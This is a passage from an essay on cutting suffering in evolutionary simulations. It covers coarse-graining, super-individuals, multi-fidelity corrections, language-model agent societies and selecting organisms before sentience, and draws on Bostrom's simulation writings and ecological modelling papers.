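A surrogate model replaces the simulation of an organism's life with a score. Coarse-graining also avoids simulating lives in detail, but it keeps organisms in the simulated world as summary quantities, such as population size and death rate. A coarse-grained population can still grow, graze and feed predators without the program simulating any individual's life. The program then needs to simulate in detail only the organisms that the researcher is studying.

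### Levels of detail

Game developers have long used a milder form of this method, because a player sees only one street at a time and a console cannot simulate every resident of a city. *Level of Detail AI for Virtual Characters in Games and Simulation*, by Wißner, Kistler and André, describes a program that puts 250 pedestrians in a model of central Augsburg and assigns each pedestrian one of eight levels of detail. The level rises with distance from the camera, and the program adds two levels if the pedestrian is out of sight. Nearby pedestrians chat with moving lips and walk around each other. Pedestrians above level 3 have no walking animation, take any route that works and pass straight through benches and other people. At level 7, the program moves them about once every 1.7 seconds.

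The researchers showed 108 people videos of the full and simplified versions. Viewers found the simplified city less busy (4.61 against 5.17 on a seven-point scale) but slightly more believable (3.81 against 3.49). That is good enough for a game, but in a simulation of evolution, prey that could walk through a predator would survive when they should have died, and the results would be wrong even if no viewer noticed.

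An evolutionary simulation could use three levels. The organisms under study would have full bodies and brains. Their neighbours would follow simple rules, such as fleeing when a predator comes within a certain distance. Everything further out would consist of population equations like this one:

n(a + 1, t + 1) = S(a) × n(a, t)

Here n(a, t) is the number of organisms of age a at time t, and S(a) is the proportion of them that survive to the next age. Another equation adds the newborns. The calculation takes no more work for a billion organisms than for a thousand. When food runs short, S(a) falls and fewer organisms reach the next age, but the program does not simulate any organism starving.

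An organism's distance from the camera is a poor guide to how much detail it needs. A faraway population that sends out migrants with new genes may affect the results more than the animals near the camera. If the researcher is interested in predation or famine, the most dangerous places will also tend to be simulated in more detail.

### How much detail the observers need

Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, applies the same reasoning to whole worlds. A simulation of human history needs only enough detail that the people inside notice no irregularities. It can omit the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in compressed form, and compute what is under a microscope only when someone is about to look. If someone spots an error, the simulator can edit that person's brain or go back a few seconds and try again. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation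 Argument FAQ*, compares this to computer games that generate the landscape as the player reaches it. In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, a painting by Bosch in a simulated room becomes a single grey rectangle whenever the character in the room turns his back.

These shortcuts simplify objects but leave minds fully simulated. Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and he expects brains to take up most of the computation. Everyone in such a simulation would still be conscious, so leaving out the Earth's core would not reduce suffering. Suffering would fall only in a variant he considers later, in which a few people are fully simulated and the rest are "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail that the fully simulated people suspect nothing. He is unsure how much this would reduce the computation, and whether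 anything could behave exactly like a human without having experiences.

Shadow-animals, which have to convince only other animals, seem easier to simulate than Bostrom's shadow-people. The prey in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation turned away from predators convincingly with a very small network. But a simulation of evolution that convinces every animal inside it could still mislead the researcher observing it from outside. Bostrom's shortcuts leave out microscopic detail that nobody observes, but he makes an exception for computers, because people build them to turn microscopic events into results they can check. Natural selection arguably needs a similar exception, because a mutation in one DNA molecule of an unobserved animal can spread through a whole species in a thousand generations.

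### Drescher's two cases

The superintelligent AI that Drescher imagines could fill in background animals statistically if it wanted to learn a civilisation's values, but not if it wanted to study evolutionary dynamics. To learn the values, it might simulate only a few thousand humans and their precursors in enough detail for them to be conscious, and the trillions of background animals would have no experiences. To study how cooperation or tool use evolves, it would have to assume the answer in order to interpolate the interactions between nervous systems.

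Drescher estimates what the detailed case would involve for the past 500 million years:

| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Simulated time | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Animals alive at any moment | 10²² |
| Neurons alive at any moment | 10²⁵ |
| Neuron-seconds per run | 10⁴¹ |
| Operations per neuron per second | 10⁷ |
| Operations per run | 10⁴⁸ |
| Organism-seconds per run | 10³⁸ |

The figure of 10⁷ operations comes from the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a detailed set of equations for how a neuron fires. Drescher assumes that the AI runs on a Dyson swarm, a cloud of solar collectors that captures all the Sun's output, and that its computers use about a million times the minimum energy physics allows. The swarm could then perform 10⁴² operations per second and finish a run in about three weeks. A million runs would take 50,000 years and contain 10⁴⁴ organism-seconds. If the AI needed to simulate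 molecules as well as neurons, a single run would take about 30 million years.

She presents this as the high end of the range. If the AI instead simulated 5,000 human-like minds in detail for a million years and interpolated everything else, the total would be about 10¹⁷ organism-seconds, which is smaller by a factor of 10²¹. The factor is only about 10¹³ if one counts neurons rather than organisms, because a human brain has vastly more neurons than a worm. Either way, no other measure in this report could reduce exposure by nearly as much.

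The case of a civilisation's values is less clear-cut, however. Drescher says elsewhere in the essay that these values have a long ancestry, including how much care parents gave their young and whether the animals lived in groups, and that the simulation has to include this ancestry to some depth. Nobody knows at the start of a run which lineage will produce the civilisation. The simulator could run everything coarsely until an intelligent species seemed likely, but then the coarse model would have determined which species that was.

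Studies of dynamics can also use more coarse-graining than her contrast suggests. Nematodes and arthropods make up most of the animals in her estimate and have most of the neurons. A study of how cooperation evolved in mammals could represent the soil fauna with equations and lose very little. This wouldn't work for a study of insects, though it could simplify the mammals instead.

### One organism that stands for many

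Ecologists have developed a compromise between simulating every animal and using equations. In *Super-individuals a simple solution for modeling large populations on an individual basis*, DeAngelis, Scheffer and colleagues (1995) note that researchers usually save computation by simulating fewer animals, which can reduce variation, make the population fluctuate irregularly, and make the results depend heavily on the random numbers. They instead give each simulated animal an extra number, the count of real animals it represents. When the count is 1, the model follows every individual. As the count rises, the model follows groups of similar animals and eventually treats all animals as the same. The rest of the model stays the same, so a researcher can change the count and see whether the results change.

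A super-individual with a count of 100 lives one life in place of 100, so it could reduce exposure by 99%. Parry and Evans (2008), in *A comparative analysis of parallel processing and super-individual methods*, tested how high the count can go, using simulated aphids spreading from the centre of a grid of 2,500 cells. They grouped aphids that started in the same cell and had the same age and form, winged or wingless. With 10,000 aphids, the population size over time matched the full model only when each super-individual represented ten aphids. Even then, the aphids stayed in too few cells and too close to where they had started, an error that checking only the totals would have missed.

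Much of the error came from Parry and Evans's rule that when a super-individual died, every aphid it represented died too. They had considered lowering each super-individual's count as its aphids died, with or without merging groups that became too small, but judged that both options would take too much computation or cope badly with differences in age. *Spatially explicit individual-based modeling using a fixed super-individual density* addresses a related problem by regrouping the super-individuals separately in each place when they become too many, too few or too unequal.

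Lowering the count is especially attractive for welfare because subtracting from a number hurts nobody. In the reference example, 10,000 super-individuals could each start with a count of 10 and reach step 30 with a count of 1. The program would record 90,000 deaths, but every organism it actually simulated would still be alive.

Mutation is harder to handle. Suppose a useful mutation occurs once in 100,000 births, so that the full reference example has one such mutant per generation on average. If the program makes one random draw for each super-individual, the mutation will appear on average only once in ten generations, and then in all ten members at once. The program could instead split off a single mutant and simulate it separately, but the number of detailed lives would rise again as mutants accumulated.

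### A mortality table for the reference example

The simplest way to simulate the reference example in less detail is to replace the 90,000 early deaths with a mortality table, which gives the chance of dying at each age. Only the 10,000 breeders then have detailed lives. Life-steps fall by 73%, from 3.7 million to 1 million per generation. If dying is as bad as the earlier calculation assumed, exposure falls by 86%, from 712,000 to 100,000 units.

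The difficulty is that the table also has to specify who dies. Suppose that half of 100,000 newborns are fast runners and half are slow, and that 12% of the fast ones and 8% of the slow ones would survive in a detailed simulation. The breeders would be 6,000 fast and 4,000 slow. A table that gave everyone a 10% chance would produce about 5,000 of each, so there would be no selection for speed. If the designer guessed 11% and 9%, speed would spread too slowly, and after ten generations 88% of the population would be fast instead of 98%.

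So the designer needs the survival rate of each type, which is often what the simulation was supposed to discover. These rates could come from a surrogate model or from a sample of lives simulated in detail. With only a table of preset rates, the simulation just works out the consequences of the selection pressures already entered. That is still useful for some questions, such as how quickly a known advantage spreads through a divided habitat. A table may also be enough if the researcher is studying something that happens between adults, such as courtship, and early deaths have little effect on it.

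Coarse models also lose individual differences. Suppose each organism needs one meal to survive, and half of a group finds two meals each while the other half finds none. Half the group survives, but a model that gives every organism the average of one meal keeps them all alive. The designer can divide the group into well-fed and hungry organisms, but has to know beforehand which differences matter.

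In small groups, averages also leave out the effects of chance. If five organisms each have a 10% chance of surviving, there is a 59% chance that none does. A population equation gives half a survivor every time, so the group never dies out. The same error makes new mutations look too successful. A mutation that raises survival from 10% to 12% begins in one newborn, which has an 88% chance of dying before it breeds. The equation counts that newborn as 0.12 of a breeder, which has 1.2 offspring because breeders average ten, so the mutation spreads in every run.

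Designers can fix this last problem without simulating any lives, by tracking whole numbers of organisms and drawing the number of survivors at random. A group of five organisms would then usually have no survivors, occasionally one, and rarely more. However, a random draw cannot provide the survival rate of a kind of mutant that has never been simulated in detail.

### Giving a restored organism a past

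A researcher may want to look closely at an organism that the program has so far represented only as part of a population total. The program then has to create an individual with a body, habits and memories that fit what has already happened in the simulation.

*Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation* (Sunshine-Hill and Badler, 2010) simulates pedestrians only in the parts of a game's city that the player can see. When a street comes into view, the program places a random number of people along it, drawn from the statistics of the whole city. At first they have no destinations. If the player follows one of them, the program invents an "alibi", such as a trip home from a restaurant, that agrees with everything the player has seen. To avoid suspicious patterns, it must choose each possible history h with probability P(h | o), the probability of that history given everything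 the player has observed (o).

The method works because, apart from return trips, these pedestrians' next errand depends on the type of building they are in and not on earlier errands or other people, so the designers can calculate the probabilities in advance. An animal's condition, however, depends on what it has learned, which parasites it has and which animals it has fought. If it has a scar from a bite, another animal must have been nearby to bite it.

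Philip Gosse's book *Omphalos* (1857) proposed that God had created the world recently but with signs of age, such as growth rings in a newly created oak and a navel on a newly created human. In *The real advantages of the simulation solution*, Crummett (2020) objects that genes, fossils, mutation rates and rocks all point independently to the same long history, so a creator would have had to coordinate them as if that history had happened. Crummett is writing about God, but a programmer who restores an animal faces the same task on a smaller scale.

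One way to get a survivor with an authentic past is to simulate lives until one fits. In the reference example, only one newborn in ten survives beyond step 30, so this takes ten attempts on average. Nine of those lives last 30 steps and one lasts 100, which makes 370 life-steps per survivor and 3.7 million for all 10,000. The full simulation required the same number, so the mortality table saves nothing. If the past also had to match ten independent facts, each with even odds, finding a match would take about a thousand times as many attempts.

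Dainton suggests in *Natural evil* that the only way to find out how a system containing living things will behave over a long period may be to build it and watch. If so, a simulation could not take shortcuts and still get the exact outcome of a particular life. But a restored animal needs only a past that could have happened, and a rough one may be enough if the study does not depend on the details.

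The designer can also switch organisms to full detail only at birth, which avoids restoring adults. A newborn has a genome and perhaps a well-fed or hungry mother, but it has no scars and few memories, so the program only has to invent a plausible pedigree. However, an adult that wanders in from the coarse region has to stay coarse. When a detailed organism leaves the study area, the program can save its state and resume it later. Dainton describes a table in an empty simulated room that continues to exist as stored information until somebody enters. A saved animal would presumably feel nothing until it was resumed, and its earlier memories would be genuine.

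Bostrom mentions that simulators might skip parts of a mental life and supply false memories of the missing time. He says this suggests a farfetched solution to the problem of evil, in which nobody has ever suffered and all memories of suffering are illusions, though it is impossible to believe this while in pain. A false memory of famine could make an animal hoard food as a real memory would, but the memory itself might cause distress. Generating a vivid memory might also require a process that itself has the experience, which is the same worry Yudkowsky has about predictors. Generating a learned preference for hoarding probably would not require such a process.

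### Whether anyone lives a coarse life

There is almost no reason to think that a population equation produces experience. The program multiplies 100,000 by 0.1, and nothing in that multiplication corresponds to an animal going hungry. Super-individuals are harder to judge, because one of them may be a fully detailed animal that represents a hundred, and it is unclear whether that animal suffers a hundred times over.

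Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, gives a reason to think that a super-individual with a count of 100 has one experience rather than 100. He argues that two computers running the same conscious mind produce two experiences, even if these are identical. Otherwise, copying a brain in severe pain would do no harm, because an identical experience would already exist. On this view, the number of experiences depends on how many times the computation takes place, and the program runs the super-individual only once. The count affects how much food the program subtracts from the environment, but it does not create more minds. Someone who thinks that identical minds share a single experience would also count one.

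Bostrom also argues that there can be a fraction of an experience. He imagines a computer that runs a conscious mind on unreliable components and, by luck, still goes through all the right states. The mind surely exists if the components are almost perfectly reliable, but not if they produce pure noise, because then the computer has only imitated the program by accident. He finds it implausible that the mind would vanish at some exact degree of unreliability, and concludes that at intermediate levels there might be, say, 0.85 of a mind. Its pain would feel just as bad from the inside, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

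A mouse simulated at a tenth of the usual resolution might feel nothing, or it might have one whole experience of a cruder kind, and a crude pain could be just as bad as a normal one. Bostrom's argument does not support the conclusion that this mouse would have a tenth of a mouse's pain, because his lucky computer goes through every step of the original program, whereas a coarse simulation runs a different and simpler program.

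Elsewhere in his paper, he considers a computer in which engineers have duplicated only some of the circuits, and argues that a duplicated part has an experience of its own only if it would have had one running alone. A designer can apply the same test to the parts that remain after a simulation is simplified. A number that represents hunger would presumably feel nothing alone, but a detailed copy of an animal's pain system might feel something, even if the rest of the animal were a few lines of code. Game developers first remove whatever players are least likely to notice, whereas designers of a humane simulation should first remove the parts most likely to support suffering, even if removing the scenery would save more computation.

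Simulating unobserved lives in less detail can greatly reduce exposure if it makes them less likely to be sentient. Suppose the 90,000 short lives in the reference example follow simple rules instead of being replaced by a table, and this lowers their chance of being sentient from 10% to 0.1%. If every life-step has intensity 1, their exposure falls from 270,000 units per generation to 2,700. If the simplification removes the landscape, the weather and most of the body but leaves the pain system intact, the chance may stay at 10% and the exposure at 270,000, even if the designer saves a lot of computation.

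## Checking a coarse simulation against a few detailed lives

A coarse simulation needs survival rates that can often be found only by simulating lives in detail, but it may not need many of those lives. Engineers face a similar problem when an accurate simulation of an aircraft takes days and a rough one takes seconds. One solution is multi-fidelity estimation, in which they run the rough model many times and the accurate one rarely, measure how the results differ, and correct the rough result. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (Peherstorfer, Willcox and Gunzburger, 2018) contrasts this with replacing the accurate model with the rough one, which usually leaves an error of unknown size. In a simulation of evolution, the accurate runs would be the lives simulated in detail, and all the others could be simulated coarsely.

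### Correcting an average

Suppose a researcher wants to know the average lifespan in one generation. The program simulates n organisms coarsely, picks m of them at random, and simulates those m again in detail. The corrected estimate is

Ê = D̄ₘ + α(C̄ₙ − C̄ₘ)

D̄ₘ is the average lifespan in the m detailed lives, C̄ₘ is the coarse average for the same m organisms, and C̄ₙ is the coarse average for all n. The number α sets how strongly the coarse results count. For example, if the detailed lives average 37.8 steps, the coarse model might give 45.8 for the same organisms and 45.0 for the whole population. The sampled organisms happen to live slightly longer than usual, so with α = 1 the estimate falls to 37.0. The coarse model overestimates lifespan by eight steps, but this error appears in both coarse averages and cancels out.

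Statisticians call the coarse result a control variate. To see how many detailed lives it saves, let σ_D and σ_C be the standard deviations of the detailed and coarse results, and let ρ be the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is then

V = σ_D²/m + (1/m − 1/n)(α²σ_C² − 2αρσ_Cσ_D)

The first term is the variance from the detailed lives alone. In the second bracket, α²σ_C² is noise that the correction adds and 2αρσ_Cσ_D is noise that it removes. The variance is smallest when α = ρσ_D/σ_C, which gives

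V = (σ_D²/m)[1 − (1 − m/n)ρ²]

When coarse lives are plentiful, m/n is close to zero and the variance is multiplied by about 1 − ρ². The number of detailed lives needed for a given precision shrinks by the same factor.

| Correlation | Variance factor | Detailed lives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 1,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 200 |

A moderate correlation therefore does little to reduce the number of detailed lives needed. The table's figures are for an unlimited supply of coarse lives. With only the 100,000 organisms in one generation of the reference example, a correlation of 0.9 requires about 2,070 detailed lives instead of 1,900.

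### Giving both versions the same luck

In *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026) point out that a coarse model can be consistently wrong and still be useful, as long as its output rises and falls with that of the detailed model. They add that the correlation has to hold for the quantity being estimated. If that quantity is survival, mostly the same organisms must survive in both models. When 10% of organisms survive in each, a correlation of 0.9 means that 91% of the survivors in the coarse model also survive in the detailed one, and a correlation of 0.5 means that 55% do.

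The mortality table from the previous section fails this test even if its rates are right. Suppose it correctly gives fast runners a 12% chance of surviving and slow ones 8%. Running speed explains only about 0.4% of the variance in who survives, because most of the variance is luck, so using the table would reduce the number of detailed lives needed by only about 44 out of 10,000. A useful coarse model has to place the same organism in the same spot as the detailed simulation does, with the same food and predators nearby.

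Random numbers complicate the comparison between coarse and detailed simulations. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) notes that most agent-based simulations in epidemiology draw all their random numbers from a single central generator. With that design, if one detailed organism uses an extra number, every later organism gets different numbers, and the two versions soon have little in common. The paper's remedy is to use the same random numbers for the same events in both simulations. This helps until the two versions behave differently. Once a detailed animal turns left where its coarse counterpart turned right, they may meet different predators, so the correlation between the two versions will probably be lower for long lives than for short ones.

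### Counting the cost in suffering

Peherstorfer and colleagues also give a rule for dividing a fixed budget between the two models. If a detailed life costs c_D and a coarse one c_C, the best number of coarse lives per detailed life is

n/m = √[c_D ρ² / (c_C(1 − ρ²))]

Compared with spending the whole budget on detailed lives, this division multiplies the variance by

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√(c_C/c_D))²

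If the correlation is 0.9 and a coarse life takes a hundredth as much computation as a detailed one, the program should run about 21 coarse lives for each detailed one, which cuts the variance by 72%. If the correlation is 0.5 and a coarse life takes a tenth as much computation, the variance rises by 5%, so it would be better to run only detailed lives.

Engineers apply these formulas to computing time. A designer who wants to limit suffering can apply them to the expected suffering in each life instead, though Peherstorfer and colleagues do not discuss this extension. If coarse lives certainly involve no suffering, c_C is zero and any correlation helps. The coarse model with a correlation of 0.5 would then reduce suffering by 25% for the same precision.

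The change can also reverse the choice of coarse model. For example, a coarse model might leave out only the pain system, take half the computing time of the full model, and have a correlation of 0.95 with it. Using it saves only 3% of the computation, so an engineer would have little reason to bother. But if leaving out the pain system does prevent suffering, the same model reduces suffering by 90%.

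If coarse lives might feel something, there is a limit to how many the program should run. Suppose they have a 0.1% chance of being sentient, against 10% for detailed lives, and are otherwise alike. Each coarse life then adds a hundredth as much expected suffering as a detailed one. At a correlation of 0.9, the mix that matches the precision of 10,000 detailed lives with the least expected suffering is about 2,300 detailed lives and 47,000 coarse ones. This mix has as much expected suffering as 2,770 detailed lives.

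### A correction for each kind of organism

Correcting an average doesn't change the simulated population. If the coarse model lets too many slow runners survive, the researcher can correct the reported survival rate, but the extra survivors still pass on their genes. A simulation of evolution therefore also needs corrections it can apply to each organism during the run.

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, developed a way to do this and demonstrated it on two versions of an oil reservoir simulator. In its simplest form, their model is

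D(x) = b × C(x) + δ(x)

Here x describes the organism and its surroundings, C(x) is the coarse prediction and D(x) is the detailed result. The number b rescales the coarse prediction, and the discrepancy δ(x) is the remaining error. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat δ as a Gaussian process, so similar organisms get similar corrections. Gaier and colleagues used the same kind of model to predict drag.

Suppose the coarse model gives every runner a 10% chance of surviving, but in the detailed lives 12% of fast runners and 8% of slow ones survive. With b = 1, the discrepancy is +2 percentage points for fast runners, −2 for slow ones and roughly zero for those in between. For a runner much faster than any yet tested, the estimated discrepancy returns towards zero and becomes less certain, so the program's prediction returns towards the coarse model's 10%.

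Measuring such a discrepancy requires simulating many lives in detail. After 1,000 detailed lives of fast runners, the standard error of their survival rate is still about 1 percentage point, half the size of the correction. For a population with hundreds of distinct types, researchers would need either a great many detailed lives or a good reason to think that similar types have similar discrepancies.

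### Choosing which lives to run

Active learning chooses each new detailed life based on what the program has already learned. The surrogate models described earlier are used in a similar way to search for the fittest genome, but here the aim is to make a particular answer more certain. Chaudhuri and Willcox describe an ideal rule that picks the run with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty per unit of cost. If cost means suffering, the rule picks a life that would reduce uncertainty by 4 units and contain 8 units of suffering over one that would reduce it by 10 and contain 50.

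This rule could avoid the detailed simulation of many of the worst lives. If researchers want to know which organisms survive, a coarse model may identify most of them as clearly safe or clearly doomed, leaving only the borderline cases to simulate in detail. A newborn with no food within reach will starve in both the coarse and the detailed model, so simulating its hunger adds almost no information.

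*Multi-fidelity methods for kinetic models of epidemic dynamics with uncertain contact structure* (Liu, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarse model to choose whole scenarios instead of individuals. It runs equations for population averages on many possible patterns of social contact, then uses a selection procedure to pick a few of those patterns for a model that tracks the full distribution of contacts. A handful of detailed runs was enough to recover the statistics of the full model, even with ten uncertain quantities. A designer could similarly use coarse runs to choose the few climates or food supplies under which to simulate lives in detail.

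Choosing the most informative lives to simulate in detail can also make the average detailed life worse. Importance sampling, another method in Chaudhuri and Willcox's review, takes more samples where rare but important events occur, then gives each of them less weight so that the estimate stays unbiased. In evolution, these events may be famines. Suppose 5% of organisms live in a famine zone where suffering is ten times as intense as elsewhere, and half the detailed lives come from that zone. The average intensity of suffering in the detailed lives rises from 1.45 to 5.5 times the level outside the zone, so the method reduces their total suffering only if it cuts the number of detailed lives by a factor of more than about 3.8.

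### Results from simulated societies

The closest published tests use large language models to control simulated people. Each decision requires a query to the model, so the number of queries would correspond to the number of detailed lives in a simulation of evolution.

Chopra, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *On the limits of agency in agent-based models*, used a framework called AgentTorch to simulate 8.4 million New Yorkers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They grouped people into "archetypes" by characteristics such as age and income, and asked the language model several times whether someone of each type would go to work. Each simulated person then made a random choice with the probability for their type. About 400 queries supplied a weekly decision for everyone. In a separate test, Chopra and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives, allowing 300 queries per step where a language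 model was involved:

| Population | Error in unemployment | Error in infections |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4 million people guided by archetypes | 24.6 | 95 |
| 8.4 million people following fixed rules | 41.1 | 2,915 |
| 300 individually simulated people, scaled up | 57.0 | 4,312 |

The figures are mean squared errors in forecasts of real data. The smallest population did worst even though each member had its own language model query, which suggests that a few detailed lives are more useful for informing a large coarse population than as a small population of their own. However, running 8.4 million individual queries was infeasible, so Chopra and colleagues could not compare archetypes with them. In another test, the predicted changes in employment correlated positively with official data in only three of the city's five boroughs. *GenWorld* (2026) also criticizes sharing archetypes because it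 can reduce the differences between individuals. Natural selection acts on those differences, so this would be a serious loss in an evolutionary simulation.

A more recent system does measure its errors. Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, simulated public opinion during a hypothetical chemical attack over eight rounds. Their program queries the language model for a few representative people and gives everyone else a weighted mixture of the answers from similar representatives. It then queries a random sample of the others and uses the errors to correct the totals, which amounts to a control variate with α = 1. It also queries the most unusual people directly, because they resemble none of the representatives.

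Zheng and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with 12,300 queries, instead of the 80,000 a full simulation would use. Using some of those 12,300 queries for checks reduced the error in the final distribution of opinions from 0.075 to 0.019, where 0 is a perfect match. With 10 million people, they used 209,900 queries instead of 80 million, and the error was 0.094. Only 54% of individuals ended up with the same opinion as in the full simulation. That may be good enough for an opinion poll, but a simulation of evolution with the same error rate would give 46% of the population the wrong genes.

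Simple sampling methods can come close to the accuracy of more complicated ones. With 15,500 queries each, Zheng and colleagues' full method had an error of 0.011, and one baseline that used stratified sampling had an error of 0.016. A designer should therefore try sampling from sensibly chosen groups before building anything more complicated.

### When evolution makes the correction out of date

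A correction measured in generation 1 may not hold in later generations. Peherstorfer and colleagues note that coarse models tend to match detailed ones well for some inputs and hardly at all for others. Evolution changes the inputs by changing the organisms, and it may favour organisms whose fitness the coarse model overestimates. If prey in the coarse model can sometimes pass through a predator's body, selection will favour prey that do it often, and the original correction won't account for this.

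Small errors also compound. Suppose the corrected model still overstates one type's relative fitness by 1%. The ratio of that type to its rival will be 2.7 times too high after 100 generations and about 21,000 times too high after 1,000. If the program instead takes a new sample of detailed lives in each generation, so that the 1% errors are independent and fall in either direction, the typical error after 1,000 generations is a factor of about 1.4. Spreading detailed lives over the whole run is therefore better than using them all at the start.

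The same problem appears in simulated societies. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, Itkin (2026) tested simple models that predict how language-model agents change their opinions. Information about an agent's neighbours improved predictions of individual decisions in all 16 settings of a public dataset, but it improved group forecasts only under some conditions. A model that predicts the next recorded decision well can still drift when it builds on its own earlier predictions. In Zheng and colleagues' check with 10,000 people, the error rose to 0.094 and then fell to 0.015 by the last round, so it did not simply accumulate, although the check covered only eight rounds, far fewer than a thousand generations.

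In the reference example, about 2,000 new detailed lives in each generation would give roughly the precision of 10,000, if the correlation stays at 0.9. At an average of 37 steps each, they live for 74,000 steps in total instead of 3.7 million, a reduction of 98%. Over 1,000 generations, early deaths in detailed lives fall from 90 million to 1.8 million. The program could reduce these deaths further by running, say, 100 detailed lives in most generations and taking a full sample only when their results don't match the current correction. Such a small sample would detect a sudden large change but could easily miss a gradual one.

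Organisms that live in groups need larger samples. A detailed animal surrounded by coarse companions may not behave as it would among detailed ones, so the program has to simulate whole herds in detail. Members of the same herd tend to have similar fates, so each one adds less information than an independent animal would. With herds of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 between the fates of any two members, the sample must be 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large as a sample of independent animals, according to a standard formula from survey statistics.

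Fresh samples also cannot supply anything the coarse model is unable to represent. If its animals have no way to use tools, tool use will never spread in the coarse population, and a few detailed animals that discover it cannot pass it on. In a study of dynamics, the spread of tool use may be the event the researcher hoped to see. To estimate how much outcomes vary, each sample has to be a whole evolutionary history. Small differences grow over a long run, so coarse and detailed histories that start alike may end with little correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, using the coarse runs reduces the number of detailed runs needed only from twenty to fifteen.

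### Whether recorded lives can be used again

The program could save the results of detailed lives and use them in later generations or other simulations. Peherstorfer and colleagues describe an optimisation method that treats data from its earlier steps as a kind of model that takes little computation. Saved results are most useful while the population still resembles the one they came from. Suppose a sample of 2,000 lives contains equal numbers of fast and slow runners, and ten generations later 98% of the population is fast. Once the program reweights the sample to match, it is about as informative as 1,040 lives drawn from the current population. The sample gives no information about a type that did not exist when it was taken.

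Reusing a record is humane only if it does not repeat the experience. On Bostrom's view, described in the previous section, running the same mind twice produces two experiences. He also argues that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible human brain state probably already exists somewhere. If identical minds shared a single experience, nobody in such a universe could cause additional pain, a conclusion he thinks we should surely reject.

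Bostrom then asks what makes two computations separate. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious mind. Someone splits every component lengthwise and slides insulation between the halves. Before the insulation is added, current blocked in one half of a wire would flow through the other half. Afterwards, each half works independently, and Bostrom concludes that one stream of experience becomes two at this point. Moving the halves apart doesn't change the number of streams. That number seems to depend on how the parts would respond if their inputs were different.

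Bostrom does not discuss stored records, but his reasoning suggests that reading one creates no experience. Changing one entry in a record of an animal's past states leaves the next entry the same, whereas in a running brain each state depends on the one before. Restarting the animal from a saved state repeats the computation, so on Bostrom's view it repeats the suffering too, even if every step is identical. A harder case is a program that loads each saved brain state in turn without calculating it from the last. The sequence matches the original, but no state produces the next, so it would probably not count as a new experience on Bostrom's account, though someone who thinks the right sequence of states is enough would disagree.

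Researchers should decide what to record before a detailed life begins. If they forget to record the energy of an animal that starves and have to run its life again, it starves a second time. Other scientists can rerun a deterministic program to confirm that the code works as described, but this also repeats every life in it. Sharing complete records would allow most checks without rerunning those lives.

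### Whether the few bear an unfair burden

When the program picks 2,000 organisms at random, their lives are no worse than they would have been in the full simulation. The program never simulates the other 98,000 in detail, so the 2,000 don't suffer in place of anyone who exists, and the usual objection to sacrificing a few for the many is hard to apply. The organisms could still object that researchers created them to suffer for the sake of a measurement, but in the full simulation 100,000 organisms would have had that objection. On a rights-based view, sampling reduces the number of wrongs but doesn't make the remaining ones permissible.

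The complaint is stronger when the program oversamples lives that are worse than average, as importance sampling may do. People who give extra weight to the worst-off might prefer a larger random sample to a smaller one drawn mostly from a famine, even if the smaller one contains less suffering in total. A designer could refuse to simulate the worst conditions in detail. The estimates would then be biased, because unbiased estimates require every kind of life to have some chance of selection, and the coarse model's errors about famine would go uncorrected.

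Researchers might also want to run one saved newborn in fifty different environments, since this removes genetic differences from the comparison. Each run starts from the same saved state, and the animal in it has no memory of the other runs, so no animal experiences more than one of the fifty lives. The fifty runs contain about as much suffering as fifty different newborns would experience in the same environments. Using identical animals lowers the total if it means the comparison needs fewer lives.

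## Selecting organisms before they can suffer

If simulated organisms develop gradually, as animals do, there may be an early period in which they cannot yet feel anything. A program could simulate each organism only to a point before sentience begins, score it there, and breed from the genomes of the best. Like a surrogate model, this method predicts how each organism would fare later instead of simulating the rest of its life, but it can base the prediction on a body and brain that have begun to grow.

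Suppose organisms in the reference example become able to suffer at step 20. The 90,000 that die at step 30 can each suffer for 10 steps, and the 10,000 breeders for 80.

| What happens at step 20 | Life-steps after onset, per generation |
|---|---|
| Every organism lives on as before | 1,700,000 |
| The program discards 90,000, and 10,000 live on to breed | 800,000 |
| The program breeds from genomes, and nobody lives on | 0 |

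Counting life-steps understates the benefit of discarding the 90,000 in time if the last two steps before an early death are twenty times as bad as ordinary steps. In that case, exposure falls by 84%, from 512,000 units to 80,000. But this assumes that all 10,000 survivors of the cut breed. If only a third of them would, the program has to keep 30,000, and the total after onset rises to 1 million life-steps.

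If no organism lives past step 20, there are no adults that hunt, court or compete. This is acceptable when the goal is a finished design, but it would defeat the purpose of most studies of evolutionary dynamics.

### How much slower evolution becomes

Animal and plant breeders often select on one trait to improve another that shares some of its genes. A formula in the University of Washington's *Lecture 6* compares this indirect selection with selecting on the desired trait itself:

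CR / R = (i_Y × r × h_Y) / (i_X × h_X)

X is the adult trait and Y is the early one. R is the progress per generation in X from selecting on X, and CR is the progress per generation in X from selecting on Y. The intensity i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average. The genetic correlation r measures how closely the genetic effects on the two traits go together. A trait's heritability is the share of its variation that comes from heritable differences, and h is the square root of heritability.

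If the selection intensities and heritabilities are equal, the ratio of early selection's progress per generation to direct selection's equals the genetic correlation, r. When r is 0.6, early selection needs about 1,670 generations to achieve what direct selection achieves in 1,000. The extra generations cause no suffering if no organism lives long enough to be able to suffer. They may not take more computation either, because a generation of 100,000 organisms that live 20 steps each uses 2 million life-steps instead of 3.7 million. Early selection uses fewer life-steps overall whenever the ratio is above 0.54.

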